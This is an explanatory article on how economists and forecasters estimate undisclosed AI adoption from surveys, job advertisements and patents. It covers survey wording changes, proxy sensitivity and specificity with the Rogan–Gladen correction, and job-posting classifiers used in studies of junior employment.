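# Estimating undisclosed AI use from public signals

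## Why AI use has to be estimated, and what the estimates are checked against

Few firms or people publish how much they use artificial intelligence, so researchers estimate this undisclosed use from public traces. These include job advertisements, patents, remarks to investors, payments to software vendors, the style of published prose and code, and purchases of specialised chips. Economists want the estimates for studies of productivity and employment, while forecasters of AI progress want them mainly for the few companies that build the strongest AI systems. Both groups need something to check their estimates against, usually a survey in which firms or workers answer a direct question about AI.

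The United States has several good surveys of AI use. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), written for the Federal Reserve, compares three estimates for late 2025. The Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS), which questions a large sample of businesses every two weeks, found that about 18% of firms used AI. The Real-Time Population Survey, which academic economists run among adults aged 18 to 64, found that about 41% of workers used generative AI (systems such as ChatGPT that produce text, images or code) for their jobs. The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta estimated from its Survey of Business Uncertainty, which questions senior executives, that 78% of the labour force worked at a firm that had adopted AI.

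### How three such different figures can all be right

An economy could have 100 firms, 99 with five employees and one with 1,400. Suppose the big firm and 17 of the small ones use AI, and 52% of the staff in those 18 firms use it. Then it would be accurate to report that 18% of firms use AI, that 78% of workers (1,485 of 1,895) have an employer that uses it, and that 41% of workers use it themselves.

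The real American economy is lopsided in the same way. Firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95% of all firms but employ 27% of workers, while the 0.9% of firms with 250 or more employ 56%. Large firms also adopt AI more often. The Census Bureau's respondents mirror the population of firms, so about 90% of them come from firms with fewer than 50 employees, compared with 38% in the Atlanta Fed's sample.

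Weighting firms by employment closes only part of the gap between the Census and Atlanta Fed figures. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney and colleagues, 2026) uses the Census survey for November 2025 to January 2026 and puts AI use at 18% of firms, or 32% when each firm counts in proportion to its employment. That difference covers 14 of the 60 points between the Census figure and the Atlanta Fed's. Allen thought sampling and the unit of analysis were probably the biggest reason for the disagreement, but judging by the reweighted figure, they look like the smaller part of it, at least for the two firm surveys.

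| Survey, late 2025 | Who answers | What the percentage counts | Estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BTOS | someone at the firm | firms that use AI | 18% |
| BTOS, weighted by employment | someone at the firm | workers whose firm uses AI | 32% |
| Real-Time Population Survey | workers | workers who use generative AI for their job | 41% |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty | senior executives | workers whose firm uses large language models | 54% |
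| Survey of Business Uncertainty | senior executives | workers whose firm uses any AI | 78% |

Part of the remaining difference may come from who answers the survey. Between 10% and 11% of BTOS respondents said they did not know whether their firm used AI. Even if all of their firms did, the rate would rise only to about 29%, so respondents' lack of knowledge cannot explain much. Executives know more, but they may feel some pressure to report AI use as a sign of efficiency. Allen noted that this pressure probably ran the other way soon after ChatGPT appeared, when companies worried about security. Nobody has measured the size of either effect.

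### What the wording does

Until the autumn of 2025 the Census Bureau asked whether a business had used AI in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services". In November 2025 it changed the phrase to "in any of its business functions". The measured rate rose from about 10% to about 17%.

The bureau had good reasons for the change. *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption*, by an economist at Ramp, which sells corporate cards and expense software, quotes the bureau's account of its interviews with respondents. Some had answered no because they did not think of their business as producing goods or services. Others answered no but later in the interview described using AI in hiring, accounting or project management. A Census economist who worked on the survey still opposed the change because it ended the data series that began in 2023.

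The jump is nearly a clean experiment. According to the Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology V6*, a government shutdown stopped the survey from 1 October to 13 November 2025, so the old and new questions never ran side by side. Under the old wording, the rate had risen by 3.9 points in the year to September. At that pace, growth during the missing weeks would account for well under one of the seven points.

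Allen found that the reported rate rose across the break by 47% in professional services and by 159% in manufacturing, so a researcher cannot join the two series by multiplying the old one by a single factor. Any study that validated its method against BTOS before November 2025 also used a benchmark that was much too low, by an amount that varied with the industry.

The new wording probably still misses some AI use. In the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026), Alexander Bick and colleagues compared BTOS with the European Union's survey of firms, which lists eight specific AI technologies and covers any business purpose. Among European firms that use AI, 21% use it in production and 35% in marketing and sales. On average across Europe, the any-purpose rate is five times the production-only rate. When the economists applied that relationship to the 7% of American firms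 that reported using AI in production in early 2025, they got an any-purpose rate of 34%, twice the rate from the reworded BTOS question. Starting from the October 2025 production rate of 10%, the prediction would be 45%.

Either the European ratio does not carry over to the United States or one general question with a few examples still misses many users. The economists leaned towards the second explanation because occasional BTOS supplements covering more technologies or business functions also find higher rates. The 17% is best read as a lower figure for fairly deliberate use.

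The share of firms reporting AI use in BTOS has risen steadily since the change. It was 17.3% for the two weeks to 16 November 2025 and 24.6% for the two weeks to 4 October 2026, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a page by the consultancy Kent Applied that republishes the Census series. For firms with 250 or more employees, Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, gives an average of 40.7% over the six latest surveys as of October.

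The question changed again on 19 October 2026, when the Census Bureau began asking businesses about "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)". The Bureau made the change because of an executive order, signed by President Trump on 29 September, that the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes as meant "to replace the term" artificial intelligence. Federal agencies must write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in official communications, as Compton (2026) reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*. The examples attached to the question have also changed since late 2025, from technologies such as machine learning and voice recognition to tasks such as marketing, coding, pricing and customer service.

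So far the new term seems to have done little damage to the series. The rate was 24.2% in the first survey that used it and 25.0% in the second. A dip of 0.4 points is well within the series' usual variation, since the rate fell by 1.4 points between two surveys in early 2026 and then recovered. But an unfamiliar term could push answers down while more familiar examples push them up, and two surveys are too few to separate these effects. The order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*. If that definition differs from what respondents understand by AI, their answers could shift again.

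Executives outside the United States also give higher figures. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) put the same questions to senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. On average across the four countries, 69% of firms used AI. The St. Louis Fed economists attribute much of the gap between this survey and BTOS to weighting. Yotzov and colleagues note that recent estimates of AI adoption from surveys, job postings and other sources differ by more than a factor of ten.

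### Whether firms use AI, and how much

All the figures so far measure *adoption*, which is whether a firm or person uses AI at all, and they depend on what counts as use. *Intensity* is how much AI the users use, for example the share of code it writes or the spending per employee. Adoption can be high while intensity is low. In *Firm Data on AI*, more than two thirds of executives used AI themselves in a typical week, for an average of 1.5 hours, and about nine in ten saw no effect on their firm's employment or productivity over the previous three years.

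Workers report much the same. In the Real-Time Population Survey, published by Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*, 40.5% of workers used generative AI for their jobs in August 2026, but they used it for only 5.3% of all work hours. In November 2025, 40.7% used it for their jobs, but only 12% had used it every day in the previous week. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, describe adoption as "widespread but shallow" because people use generative AI in a great many occupations and tasks, but in most of them fewer than half of workers do.

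Those November and August rates are similar despite being nine months apart, but the same survey found a higher share of workers using AI between them. In May 2026 it put use at 45.2% of workers and 6.3% of hours, as Nordqvist (2026) reported in *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI*. The share of workers therefore rose by more than four points and then fell by nearly five, which is a lot for a national survey. Workers may have cut back over the summer, or the online sample may have drawn a different mix of people. Either way, a single wave is a poor basis for saying that adoption has sped up or stalled.

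Intensity matters more than adoption for most of the questions people ask about AI, but it is harder to measure. Adoption also has less room to grow. If 78% of the labour force already works at an adopting firm, that share can rise by little more than a quarter, while the 5.3% share of hours could multiply many times over. Hours are an imperfect measure of intensity because they count only the time a person spends with the tool. An AI agent, a system that carries out a long task by itself, may run all night after one minute of instruction.

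### Why surveys are not enough

One reason researchers turn to job advertisements and code repositories is that surveys lack detail. The Census Bureau sends BTOS to panels of about 200,000 firms, and 10% to 15% respond, Goldschlag reports in *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI*, an essay for the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank. The bureau also withholds about 28% of the state-level figures to protect respondents' confidentiality. A survey like this can give a national rate, but outsiders cannot use it to find out whether a particular company uses AI, and it does not cover the years before the question was asked.

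The other limit is that much AI use goes unreported. A firm may know how much AI it uses but not disclose it, because the number would help competitors or because no one requires disclosure. Among such firms, the leading AI labs matter most to forecasters.

In other cases the firm itself does not know how much AI its staff use, because they use it without telling the firm. Allen cites surveys from 2023 and 2024 in which a sizeable amount of employees' AI use happened without management's knowledge or approval. Allen doubts that this "shadow AI" still explains much of the gap between worker and firm surveys, given how many executives now report adoption. That doubt is reasonable for adoption, where one known use is enough for a yes, but less so for intensity, because an executive who knows about the company's chatbot licence may not know about an engineer who pastes work into a private account.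 Goldschlag adds that workers can also be unaware of their own AI use when the AI is built into specialised software.

Finally, a firm may disclose selectively, announcing a customer-service assistant to investors but leaving out the AI that screens job applicants. A firm that wants to look modern may also exaggerate the importance of a small trial, so relying on disclosures can bias an estimate in either direction.

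Public statements don't show whether a silent firm uses AI, and they give a misleading picture of a firm that discloses selectively. Payment records don't depend on disclosure, but they miss employees who use free accounts. In one index built on these records, more than half of businesses were paying for AI by September 2026, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026).

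### Measuring the errors of a proxy

A *proxy* is something outsiders can observe that tends to rise and fall with AI use and is used to estimate it. Suppose a researcher counts a firm as an AI user if it has advertised a job that mentions generative AI. Among 1,000 firms, 210 actually use AI and 790 do not. Of the users, 42 have placed such an advertisement. So have 8 of the non-users, perhaps because a manager thought the phrase would attract applicants. The proxy flags 50 firms, or 5%.

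Three ratios describe the proxy's performance. *Sensitivity* is the share of users that the proxy flags (42 out of 210, or 0.20). *Specificity* is the share of non-users that it leaves unflagged (782 out of 790, or 0.99). *Precision* is the share of flagged firms that are users (42 out of 50, or 0.84).

Precision is the easiest of these to measure, since a researcher can read the 50 flagged firms' advertisements by hand. Sensitivity is the hardest because it requires a list of real users from a source other than the proxy, which missed 168 firms because they left no such trace in advertisements. A study that reports high precision but not sensitivity shows that most of its flagged cases are genuine, but not how many users it missed.

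Such a study can still supply a *floor*, an estimate that counts only visible cases, so the true figure is at least as high. If the researcher checks the 50 firms and throws out the 8 false ones, the remaining 42 prove that at least 4.2% of firms use AI. The raw 5% is not strictly a floor, because it includes false alarms. It is far below the true figure here, but when a behaviour is rare, false alarms can make up most of a raw count and push it above the true figure. If only 10 of the 1,000 firms used AI, the same proxy would flag 2 of them and about 10 non-users. The count would be 1.2%, above the true 1%, and precision would fall to about 17%.

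With sensitivity and specificity in hand, a researcher can work back from the observed share to the true one. Flagged firms come from two groups, users whom the proxy catches and non-users whom it flags by mistake:

observed share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

Collecting the terms that contain the true share gives

observed share = (1 − specificity) + true share × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

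and therefore

**true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)**

Epidemiologists use the same formula, called the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to correct disease surveys for imperfect tests. The numerator subtracts the false positives, and the denominator scales up the result to account for users the proxy missed. In the example, where the proxy flags 5% of firms, the formula gives (0.05 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.20 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.04 / 0.19, or about 21%, which matches the share of AI users built into the example.

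The correction is only as good as the two error rates that go into it, and it magnifies mistakes. Dividing by 0.19 means that an error of one point in the observed share becomes an error of more than five points in the result. The true share implied by the same 5% varies a great deal with modest changes in the assumptions:

| | Sensitivity 0.10 | Sensitivity 0.20 | Sensitivity 0.30 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
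| Specificity 0.98 | 37.5% | 16.7% | 10.7% |
| Specificity 0.99 | 44.4% | 21.1% | 13.8% |
| Specificity 1.00 | 50.0% | 25.0% | 16.7% |

Estimating the proxy's error rates also depends on the surveys. A researcher could estimate sensitivity by dividing the 4.2% of firms that the proxy correctly flags by the BTOS adoption rate. This gives 0.42 with the old question's 10%, 0.25 with the new question's 17%, and 0.12 with the 34% that the European comparison predicts. The advertisements are the same in each case, but how much activity counts as using AI differs, so a sensitivity figure means little without the definition behind it.

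### When the proxy changes and AI use does not

A wrong sensitivity gives a wrong estimate of AI use at any single date, and a sensitivity that changes over time can create a false trend. If the true share of firms using AI stays at 21% but sensitivity rises from 0.20 to 0.40, perhaps because employers have learned to put "generative AI" into advertisements for jobs that already involved it, the proxy will flag 9.2% of firms instead of 5%. A researcher who still corrects with the old sensitivity will report that adoption has doubled, from 21% to 43%, although the true share has not changed.

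The error can also hide a real change. If true adoption doubles to 42% while sensitivity halves to 0.10, the proxy flags 4.8% of firms and the series looks flat. This is quite likely as a technology becomes ordinary, since people stop mentioning tools that everyone uses. The BTOS rewording is a documented case of the first error. Someone who downloaded the series without reading the notes would have seen adoption appear to rise by 70% within about two months. The Census Bureau announced its change, but employers, programmers and software vendors don't announce changes in the traces they leave, so a researcher may notice only much later.

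Drift is a particular concern for forecasters because they are looking for a *takeoff*, a period in which AI progress speeds up sharply, in most accounts because AI does much of the research. The early evidence would probably be a sudden acceleration in AI use at a few companies, but a change in how visible that use is can produce the same acceleration in the estimates.

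## Job postings: finding firms that hire people to install AI

A company that wants to build AI into its work often has to hire someone to do it. The job advertisement is public and dated, and it usually names the employer, so it gives outsiders detail that surveys lack. But an advertisement shows only that a company intends to hire, and estimating AI use from it takes several error-prone steps.

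### Tracing AI specialists in the 2010s

The method began with machine learning, which few firms could use without specialists. Babina, Fedyk and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence, firm growth, and product innovation*, worked from 180 million American job advertisements that the data company Burning Glass had tagged with the skills each required. A hand-written list of AI terms would have included irrelevant ones and missed new ones, so they scored each skill by how often it appeared alongside unmistakable AI skills such as machine learning or computer vision:

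AI score of a skill = advertisements requiring it that also mention a core AI skill / all advertisements requiring it

TensorFlow, a software library for machine learning, scored 0.9, and Microsoft Office scored 0.003. An advertisement counted as an AI job if the average score of its skills was above 0.1. One that asked for TensorFlow, Microsoft Office and eight skills with a score of zero would average 0.09, just below the threshold.

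The economists then searched a database of 535 million résumés for the 67 highest-scoring terms, and used the share of a firm's staff in AI jobs as their main measure. They preferred résumés to job postings because a firm may fail to fill a vacancy, or may gain its AI staff by buying another company. The two sources gave only moderately similar rankings of firms by AI jobs. The rank correlation, which would be 1 if the rankings were identical, rose from 0.32 in 2010 to 0.57 in 2018. Among firms of similar size, industry and location, it was higher but fell from 0.83 to 0.67 over the same years.

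Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, added a language model to the procedure. They searched LinkedIn profiles for "AI integrators", specialists who adapt or develop AI applications for their own employer, and had the model extract what each person had built. For example, it extracted two applications from one JPMorgan Chase employee's job description, one for forecasting risk and fraud in lending and one for assessing credit risk. The model extracted more than a million applications from about 500,000 jobs. The data end in 2023, so they mostly cover AI from before ChatGPT.

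### From 199 million advertisements to 10,433 adopters

In *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) applied the idea to generative AI. They went back to using job advertisements because only about 42% of recent LinkedIn job entries have a description. The May 2026 version of the paper covers 281,111 American firms and the 199 million advertisements they placed between September 2021 and March 2025.

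They first searched the advertisements for terms such as "ChatGPT", "Copilot", "large language model" and "prompt engineering", and found at least one in about 603,000 of them, or 0.3%. A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, then classified each of these by whether the new employee would build or operate systems based on language models, merely use such tools, do both or do neither. The 131,845 advertisements for people who would build or operate the systems, 22% of those the keyword search found, are the *GenAI integrator postings*.

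The model accepted an advertisement for a developer to "integrate AI models into existing systems and applications". It rejected one for a customer service representative at a recruitment software company that mentioned generative AI only when describing itself. A keyword search alone would have counted both.

Hosseini and Lichtinger call a firm an adopter if it placed at least one integrator posting in those 43 months. The 10,433 adopters make up 3.7% of the firms and 16% of the employment. Adopters average 546 employees and non-adopters 108. In the information sector 12.3% of firms qualify, compared with 0.7% in health care and social assistance. The sample omits about 800 of the largest firms so that a few outliers do not drive the results, and Hosseini and Lichtinger think the omitted firms would very likely qualify as well.

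Under the one-posting rule, a firm that posts more jobs is more likely to qualify as an adopter, even if nothing else about it differs. If the language model wrongly accepted one posting in 100,000, a firm with 1,000 postings would have a 1% chance of being misclassified as an adopter, and a firm with 50,000 would have a 39% chance. Large firms also have more opportunities to place a genuine integrator posting. Part of the size gap between adopters and non-adopters therefore comes from the counting rule.

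Hosseini and Lichtinger support their classifier with examples and manual inspection but don't measure its precision. The timing of adoption allows a rough estimate. Before 2023, when few firms had any generative AI to integrate, about 30 firms a month placed their first integrator posting. If all of those were false alarms and they continued at the same rate for 43 months, they would account for about 1,300 of the 10,433 adopters, which implies a precision of about 88%. Some of the early postings were surely genuine, so the true figure could be higher. But employers began to mention generative AI much more loosely after ChatGPT appeared, so false alarms probably became more common.

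A constant error rate cannot explain the later growth, since the number of new adopters reached 456 in August 2023 and 574 in March 2025. Some of these firms are consultancies that sought people to install AI for clients. Hosseini and Lichtinger keep them in the count because they reasonably assume that a firm selling this service also uses AI.

### Whether workers at these firms mention AI more

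To test the classification, the two economists searched 18.3 million LinkedIn job descriptions for AI terms. Between early 2021 and late 2024, the share of descriptions with such a term rose by about 3.5 percentage points at adopters and by 0.7 points at non-adopters. In a regression that compares each firm with itself over time, the extra rise at adopters was 1.35 points, or 43% of their level before ChatGPT. This is good evidence that integrator postings identify firms where AI work grew unusually fast.

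The same numbers also show that the postings miss a lot. Among non-adopters, the share of job descriptions that mention AI rose by 0.7 points from only 0.8%, so it nearly doubled. These firms also have 84% of the employment. If job descriptions are distributed like employment, about half of the increase in AI mentions came from non-adopters (0.84 × 0.7 is about 0.59 points, compared with 0.16 × 3.5 = 0.56 for adopters). Some of these mentions have nothing to do with generative AI, because the search terms included older ones such as "machine learning".

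### The fall in junior employment

Hosseini and Lichtinger built the measure to test whether generative AI reduces demand for junior staff. Junior employment at adopters and non-adopters moved in parallel until the end of 2022. It began to fall at adopters in the first quarter of 2023, and after six quarters it was about 9% lower relative to non-adopters. Senior employment at adopters continued to rise as before. Most of the gap came from hiring, as adopters hired about four fewer junior workers per quarter than non-adopters.

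The timing of the decline in junior hiring fits the proxy poorly. The comparison labels a firm an adopter for the whole period, even if its first integrator posting came in 2025. With about 30 firms a month placing their first such posting, only around one adopter in twenty had done so by the end of 2022, yet the decline starts immediately afterwards. The authors suggest that firms held back on hiring because they expected AI to take over junior tasks soon. Alternatively, the adopters may be mostly large, technology-heavy firms that had other reasons to hire fewer juniors in 2023.

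To address this, they compared juniors with seniors inside the same firm, allowing for trends in each industry, and again found a gap of about 9%. They also found that adopters had not reacted more strongly to earlier interest-rate shocks. In the test most relevant to the proxy, they lined firms up by the date of their first integrator posting. Junior employment followed the same path as at other firms for the two years before that date, began to fall about two quarters after it, and was 8% lower after eight quarters. So the date of the first posting does seem to help indicate when a firm began using AI, although the firm may have started earlier or later.

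### Silent adoption

A firm that uses generative AI without placing an integrator posting counts as a non-adopter. Hosseini and Lichtinger call this "silent" adoption and give the example of employees using AI tools that the firm has not integrated into its work. They describe their measure as conservative because it is more likely to miss an adopter than to misclassify a non-adopter.

Silent adopters do limited damage to the employment result. If they cut junior jobs as much as the visible adopters did, their presence in the comparison group shrinks the measured gap:

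measured gap = true effect × (precision − share of AI users among unflagged firms)

If 90% of flagged firms and 10% of unflagged firms use AI, a measured effect of 9% would correspond to a true effect of about 11%. But an employee who uses a chatbot on their own initiative may not change the firm's hiring plans. In that case, the 9% describes only firms that integrated AI deliberately.

Silent adoption is a much bigger problem for estimating how many firms or people use AI. In August 2024, 33% of American workers used generative AI for their jobs, according to the Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy, Accessible Data* (2026). Suppose the same was true of the workers in Hosseini and Lichtinger's sample. Adopters employ only 16% of those workers, so even if all of an adopter's employees used generative AI, at least half of the users would work at firms classified as non-adopters.

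The two economists also tried a wider measure, which adds firms where at least one worker's LinkedIn description describes integration work. This raises the share of adopters from 3.7% to 13.6%, and the fall in junior employment stays about the same size. If all of these firms are real adopters, job postings alone identified 27% of them. The sensitivity would be lower if some adopters appear in neither source, and higher if some of the added firms are not adopters.

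### Estimating sensitivity from the Census survey

BTOS provides a check that does not depend on LinkedIn. *The Emerging AI 'Révolution Tranquille' in America* (Malik, 2025) reports that the survey's adoption rate was around 7% of firms in spring 2025, just after the advertisement data end. If every firm with an integrator posting uses AI, the sensitivity is 3.7 / 7, or about 0.53. At the 88% precision estimated above, it is 0.47.

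The comparison is rough for several reasons, and the errors do not all run in the same direction:

- Hosseini and Lichtinger count firms that placed an integrator posting at any time in 43 months, while the survey asked about use in the last two weeks. This makes the sensitivity look too high.
- Their firms are larger than the survey's, since each had to have at least 20 new positions after the start of 2021. In about March 2025, 11.1% of firms with 250 or more employees used AI, compared with 6.3% of smaller ones, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *New Advocacy Article Highlights Small Businesses Closing the AI Adoption Gap* (2025). Dividing by 11.1% gives a sensitivity of 0.33.
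- The survey then asked only about AI used to produce goods or services. With the 34% that the European comparison predicts for all business purposes, the sensitivity drops to 0.11.
- The survey covers every kind of AI, including older machine learning, whereas the integrator postings concern generative AI alone. The sensitivity to generative AI is therefore higher than these ratios suggest.

The two largest corrections, for firm size and for the wording of the question, both lower the figure, so a sensitivity between 0.1 and 0.3 seems more plausible than 0.5. The advertisements cover employment better than firms because large employers advertise more. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* gives BTOS adoption figures for late 2025 of 18% of firms and 32% of employment. The adopters identified from advertisements make up 3.7% of firms, about a fifth of the survey's share, but 16% of employment,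 half of the survey's share. The survey figures are at least eight months newer, so only the contrast between the two ratios is informative.

Dividing one rate by another also doesn't show whether the same firms are behind both. Hampole and colleagues came closer to testing this. They grouped firms by sector and size, then compared the share in each group with an AI worker identified from résumés to the share that reported AI use in BTOS. The correlation was 0.9, so their measure is a good guide to which kinds of firms use AI more. The levels could still be wrong, because a measure that found exactly one in ten AI-using firms in every group would have a correlation of 1.

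### What employers mean when they mention AI

A simpler measure counts every firm whose job postings mention AI, without using the language model. Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, found that about 2% of American firms on the site had at least one such posting in 2018 and 5.7% in November 2025. Almost 90% of the postings that mentioned AI came from 1% of firms. Among the 1% of firms that advertised the most jobs, 49.9% had mentioned AI in 2025, compared with 11.1% of the top third and 1.3% of the bottom third.

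Among firms that mention AI in any job advertisement, the share of advertisements mentioning it rose from 25% in 2018 to 41% in late 2025. This share measures how much of a firm's hiring involves AI. The job site Indeed treats it as a measure of AI intensity, but a firm could use AI heavily without hiring anyone for it.

Employers mean quite different things by these mentions. In a separate analysis of advertisements from July 2024 to June 2025, Indeed Hiring Lab grouped them by the words surrounding each AI term:

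| Context of the AI mention | Share of advertisements that mention AI |
| --- | --- |
| Building AI or working directly with AI models | 52% |
| AI tools that the employer uses in recruitment | 14% |
| Matching truck drivers with loads | 1% |
| No clear context | about 25% |

The remainder covers systems design and services such as chatbots. In food preparation jobs, 95% of the mentions were about recruitment tools, such as an AI-driven hiring platform to which a restaurant sends applicants. The vague quarter includes phrases such as "we are an AI-first company".

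The precision of a keyword count depends on what it is supposed to find. Its precision is little more than half when it is used to find firms that are hiring people to work with AI. But the restaurant does use AI in a business function, which has been enough for a yes in BTOS since November 2025. Hosseini and Lichtinger's classifier would discard the restaurant's advertisement, which is correct for their purpose but misses a real AI user.

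### Joining advertisements to the survey

*AI Adoption and Firms' Job-Posting Behavior* (Liu and Webber, 2026), by two Federal Reserve economists, compares job advertisements with BTOS responses. The advertisements come from Lightcast, the successor to Burning Glass, which gathers them from more than 65,000 sources. In 2025, 5.5% of firms in the Lightcast data had an AI-related advertisement, while 10% of BTOS respondents reported using AI. Liu and Webber note that asking for AI skills indicates particularly intensive use, since many people work with AI though their job descriptions don't mention it.

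Liu and Webber could not check whether the 5.5% were among the 10%, because they matched the survey to the advertisements by industry, not by firm. Across 72 industries, those with more AI use did not later advertise fewer jobs. Liu and Webber then measured AI adoption from each firm's own advertisements and found effects close to zero. They do not claim that their estimates are causal, but if the estimates were, AI would have raised the number of advertisements in 2025 by between 0.04% and 0.13%.

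Hosseini and Lichtinger, by contrast, found that adopters' advertisements fell sharply relative to those of non-adopters from early 2023. The studies may not conflict. Liu and Webber's data start in September 2023 and their firm-level estimates compare each firm with itself, so a drop before then would not show up. They also measure adoption by the share of a firm's advertisements that ask for AI or machine learning skills, which includes many firms that were hiring data scientists long before ChatGPT. Still, a claim about employment based on "AI adoption measured from job postings" is ambiguous unless the writer specifies the measure.

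### As AI stops needing a specialist

In the 2010s, a firm that wanted a fraud-detection model usually needed someone to build it, so job advertisements and résumés were a natural place to look for evidence of AI use. A firm can now give its staff a chatbot by paying for a subscription. Hampole and colleagues cite BTOS results from the early months of generative AI showing that, weighted by employment, about half of firms had recently trained existing staff to use AI and only about 10% had hired people with AI training. These shares presumably refer to firms that already used AI, since around 5% of all firms did so at the time, according to BTOS. If so, most firms using AI would not have shown up in hiring data.

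If advertisements are becoming a worse guide, the share of firms that mention AI in them should be falling behind the share that report using it. The available figures point that way:

| Advertisement measure | Firms flagged | Firms using AI in BTOS | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Indeed Hiring Lab, start of 2024 | 3.9% | 3.7% to 5.4% | 0.72 to 1.05 |
| Hosseini and Lichtinger, to March 2025 | 3.7% | about 7% | 0.53 |
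| Liu and Webber, 2025 | 5.5% | 10% | 0.55 |
| Indeed Hiring Lab, November 2025 | 5.7% | 10% (old question) | 0.57 |
| Indeed Hiring Lab, November 2025 | 5.7% | 17% (new question) | 0.34 |

Only the Indeed rows use the same measure at two dates. The 3.9% is calculated from Indeed's statement that the share rose by 1.8 points from the start of 2024 to the end of 2025. The survey range beside it comes from *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time*, which covers September 2023 to February 2024. Under the old question, the ratio fell from at least 0.72 to 0.57. The decline is modest and rests on two dates and a rounded survey figure, but it happened even though employers were putting AI terms into a growing share of their advertisements. The ratios are not sensitivities, because a quarter of the mentions Indeed studied had no clear context.

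Job advertisements are also a weaker signal if AI reduces hiring. A firm that replaces junior recruits with AI posts fewer advertisements and so has fewer chances to be flagged, and a firm that stops hiring disappears from the data. The method could therefore miss some of the firms that AI has changed the most.

Employers may keep advertising for people to install AI, because connecting an AI agent to a company's records, permissions and customer systems takes more work than buying a chatbot subscription. The number of new adopters per month was still rising when Hosseini and Lichtinger's data ended. If that continues, integrator postings will become a weaker measure of adoption but could remain a useful sign that a named firm is rebuilding part of its work around AI. Even that use may not last, since coding agents can do some of the integration.

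Integrator postings do not help estimate AI use at the leading AI labs. Hosseini and Lichtinger instructed their language model to exclude developer jobs at companies such as OpenAI, because those employees produce AI and the study was about firms that install it. Including those jobs would not help, since a lab that builds its own models has little reason to advertise for someone to introduce them to its staff.

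## Patent language: tracing a technology from invention to use

Patents can appear when an AI technology is invented, years before employers decide to use it and advertise for staff. A patent gives its owner exclusive rights to an invention for a limited time, and in exchange the owner must publish a description of it. Researchers can pick out the new words in these descriptions and look for them in what employers and executives later write and say.

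*The diffusion of new technologies* (Kalyani, Bloom and colleagues, 2025) traces 1,286 technologies, including machine learning, from invention to use. It starts from about three million patents that American inventors applied for between 1976 and 2014.

### Finding the phrases

The economists narrowed the text of the patents down in five steps:

1. They listed every two-word phrase that occurs at least twice in a patent, which gave 17 million phrases. Single words are too ambiguous, since "cloud" has everyday meanings and "cloud computing" does not.
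2. They deleted any phrase that also occurs in a large sample of American English from before 1970. This left 1.5 million.
3. They kept phrases whose patents had together collected at least 1,000 citations, adjusted for what is normal in the same field and year. This left 36,563.
4. They looked up each phrase on Wikipedia and kept it if the article had sections such as "applications" or "operation". They dropped it if the article had sections such as "symptoms" or "mitigation", which removed new problems ("greenhouse gases") and management terms ("performance metrics"). This left 4,277.
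5. They dated each phrase by its *emergence year*, the first year in which at least 100 patents (weighted by citations) used it and the number then grew by 10% or more a year for five years. Phrases with no such year, such as "diesel fuel", dropped out.

The remaining 1,899 phrases describe the 1,286 technologies. Machine learning emerged in 1994 by this definition.

The Wikipedia step is the weakest. Three research assistants classified 700 of the matches by hand and agreed with the filter on what was a technology 73% of the time. A manual review removed 63 of the 276 technologies that executives mentioned most. Kalyani and colleagues report that their main findings held after this and many other changes to the procedure.

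They then searched for the phrases in 321,373 earnings calls, in which executives discuss results with investors, and in about 200 million job advertisements from 2010 to 2019. About 51 million advertisements mentioned at least one of the technologies. The economists ignored the first and last 50 words of each advertisement, where employers tend to describe themselves. In a sample of 1,000, 91% of the remaining mentions concerned a task in the job, compared with 80% without the trimming. Indeed Hiring Lab could tie only 52% of AI mentions to building AI or working with models, but the test here was looser, since a job that involves tapping a touch screen also counted.

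### How slowly technologies spread

To measure the spread, Kalyani and colleagues compared each American urban area's share of the advertisements for a technology with its share of all advertisements:

relative share = area's share of advertisements mentioning the technology / area's share of all advertisements

The summary measure is the standard deviation of the relative shares divided by their mean. It is 0 when a technology is spread evenly, because every relative share is then 1. The measure falls by 18.5% in the first decade after a technology emerges, and at that pace an even spread would take more than 50 years. Comparing older technologies with newer ones, instead of following each one over time, gives 82 years. The data cover only about the first 30 years of a technology's life, so they support little more precision than "several decades."

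Technologies spread slowly between firms too. Among 10,496 larger employers, concentration fell by 1.6% a year. In a technology's emergence year, the firms responsible for most of its early patents had a relative share of the advertisements more than 20 times that of other firms, and this advantage shrank by only 2.3% a year.

Advertisements for using a technology spread out about 2.6 times as fast as those for researching, developing or producing it. Kalyani and colleagues classed an advertisement as research, development or production if a phrase such as "to design" appeared within 15 words of the technology, and as use otherwise. The classification is crude, since a manual check found it right for 63% of the first group and 68% of the second. Such errors blur the two groups together, so the true difference is probably larger. The place or firm that patented a technology therefore remains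 a reasonable guide to who develops it decades later, but becomes a poorer guide to who uses it.

These rates predate generative AI and concern jobs, so they don't show how quickly people take up a tool they can open in a browser.

### What a patent shows about a firm

A patent shows that its original applicant claimed an invention, either in AI itself or in something that uses AI. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of an American system that uses machine learning to forecast hazards and map the infrastructure at risk. Somebody had to work with machine learning to build it. A firm that buys a finished AI tool usually has no invention to patent.

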